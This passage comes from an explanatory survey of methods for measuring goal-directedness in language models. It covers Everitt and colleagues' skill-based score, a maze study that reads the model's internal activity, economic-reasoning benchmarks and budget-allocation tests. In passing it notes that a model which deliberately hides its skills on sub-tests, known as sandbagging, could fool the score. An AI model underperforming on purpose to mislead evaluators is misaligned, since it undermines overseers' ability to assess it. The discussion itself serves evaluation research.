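Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took a different approach. They defined goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". To measure it, they tested a model's skills separately, predicted how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compared the prediction with what it did:

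goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its skills allow, even if it did the task badly. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added errors from the separate test to the true heights and picked the two blocks that now looked tallest. They used the average true height of these towers as the predicted result.

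Suppose random towers average 15 cm and the prediction is 17 cm, but the model's own towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The blocks might have allowed 17.5 cm, but the model doesn't lose points for a height it couldn't reach with its measuring skill.

In the other three tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build those towers despite distractions and disrupted actions, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each of three block counts.

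Most models fell short of their predicted results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of its predicted result.

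Everitt and colleagues also checked whether long conversations had made the models worse. They led the Gemini models through the sub-tasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the whole task, so conversation length was not the full explanation.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable, though it is less clear whether it measures how committed they are to the goal. A model may be able to measure, plan and build but have trouble keeping track of all three at once. The score would count that as weak pursuit of the goal, even though it would be a failure of competence. In three of the four tasks, the researchers had to prompt the models to consider that their first idea might not be the best.

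A shortfall can also come from a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. A model that makes little effort but has no competing goal could get the same score.

The method also assumes that a model tries at least as hard on the small tests as on the large task. If the model in our example had measured just as carelessly in the separate test, the prediction might have been 16.5 cm and its score would have been a perfect 1. A model that deliberately hid its skills in the small tests could also get a perfect score.

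Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to attribute goals. They cite *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which argues that behavioural methods break down when goals are vague, the situation is uncertain or several agents interact. In their own experiment, the language model GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way through mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves in these mazes took it towards the key. It might have wanted the key or wrongly thought it needed one.

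Arghal and colleagues also used the model's internal activity to predict where it believed it and the goal were in the maze. This gave them a rough map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A tester could therefore check whether a wrong turn led toward the goal on that map. If it did, that would point to a false belief rather than a different goal.

### Testing the right skill

Ability tests can separate the two agents behind Record 1, but only if we test the right skill. Suppose both agents can calculate costs and pick the best bundle when we give them the odds. We then ask each agent for the odds. The mistaken agent answers that state A has a probability of one quarter. It bought the best bundle given that belief, so its goal-directedness is 1.

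The agent that favours B answers one half, so we predict it will buy (6, 3). That bundle gives an expected log payoff of about 1.445, compared with 1.301 for what the agent bought and an average of 1.138 for random choices. The agent's score is (1.301 − 1.138)/(1.445 − 1.138), or about 0.53. If we had tested only arithmetic and not asked about the odds, both agents would have scored 0.53.

The number also depends on how we score the outcome. If we use the product *a* × *b* instead of the expected logarithm, the score of 0.53 becomes 0.25, even though both formulas rank all bundles in the same order. GARP doesn't have this problem because it uses only rankings.

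*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) lists 64 elements of economic rationality, from arithmetic to strategic reasoning, and provides multiple-choice questions for 49 of them. It also maps which of these skills depend on others. For example, removing bad strategies from a game requires reading a table of payoffs and ranking outcomes consistently. If a model fails at the harder skill, a tester can check the simpler ones to find where the failure starts.

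Raman and colleagues tested 14 models. Those with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat guessing. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the 14, did no better than chance on the hardest levels. These models are now old, but the questions are still useful for diagnosis. *STEER-ME* (2025) adds 58 elements of reasoning about supply and demand and generates fresh questions, so that developers can't train models on the answers.

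Ability tests are better at supporting a diagnosis of incompetence than at ruling it out. If an agent can't calculate an expected payoff in a simple question, that is a good explanation for its bad investments. But an agent that answers the question correctly may still fail to do the calculation in the middle of a long task.

### Dividing effort between problems

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested one such difficulty directly in *R³-Bench*. They asked models to solve as many of six problems as possible under a single shared limit on how much text they could write or how many actions they could take. Like our investor, the model had to divide a fixed budget, but here the budget was its own effort.

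The researchers set each model's limit at 20% or 80% of what it normally used. They also ran each problem alone at several budget levels, five times per level, to see how often the model solved it. From these results, they calculated which division of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers. The gap between that best possible score and the actual score measures the loss from dividing effort badly.

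The table shows results for three models that could use tools, at the 20% limit. Each entry gives the average number of correct answers out of six, followed by the number under the best allocation.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Abstract reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.64 / 4.96 | 1.92 / 2.00 | 1.80 / 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.46 / 4.46 | 2.24 / 3.56 | 3.77 / 3.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.48 / 5.28 | 2.60 / 4.90 | 4.36 / 5.06 |

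The best allocation beat the model's own in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, limit and access to tools, and tied in the other. The comparison is unfair to the models because the researchers chose the best allocation with hindsight. With only five runs per level, they would also sometimes have picked a level at which the model had been lucky. But simpler comparisons also suggest that the models' own allocations could have been better. At the 80% limit without tools, an equal split would have beaten at least three of the six main models. Without tools, all six were also less accurate on the last problem than on the first, although the order was random.

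The models had solved many of the missed problems when given each one alone, so the gap doesn't come mainly from an inability to solve them. But dividing effort among problems also takes skill, so a model that aims for as many correct answers as possible but misjudges when to move on could show the same gap as one that prioritizes the problem it is working on.

A further experiment supports poor judgement as the explanation in programming. Wang and colleagues made three models try every problem once before spending more on any of them. This gave the models a better strategy for the same goal, and all three solved more programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose from 2.60 to 4.10. In abstract reasoning, however, the model Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48.

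### How the approaches compare

Repeated sampling is good at finding random error, but it separates mistakes from goals no better than a consistency test does. Ability tests can do better because they hold the agent's abilities fixed. They depend on the tester choosing the right skills to test and on the agent trying its best.

| Approach | What it holds fixed | What it can distinguish | What it confuses |
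|---|---|---|---|
| GARP and the CCEI | One goal across all choices | Choices that fit some goal and choices that fit none | Steady mistakes and different goals; random mistakes and changing goals |
| Elicited beliefs | The probabilities the agent reports | False beliefs and different preferences | Misreported beliefs and different preferences |
| Bias and variance (Hägele and colleagues) | The question and its right answer | Errors that recur and errors that vary | Steady mistakes and different goals; slips and switching between goals |
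| Goal-directedness (Everitt and colleagues) | Skill on sub-tasks | Lacking a skill and not using it | Low effort, competing goals and trouble combining skills |
| Tests of economic skills (Raman and colleagues) | The objective stated in each question | Skills the agent shows and skills it doesn't | Lacking a skill and hiding it |
| Shared budgets (Wang and colleagues) | Success on single problems and the total budget | Inability to solve problems and poor division of effort | Misjudging where effort will pay off and caring more about some problems |
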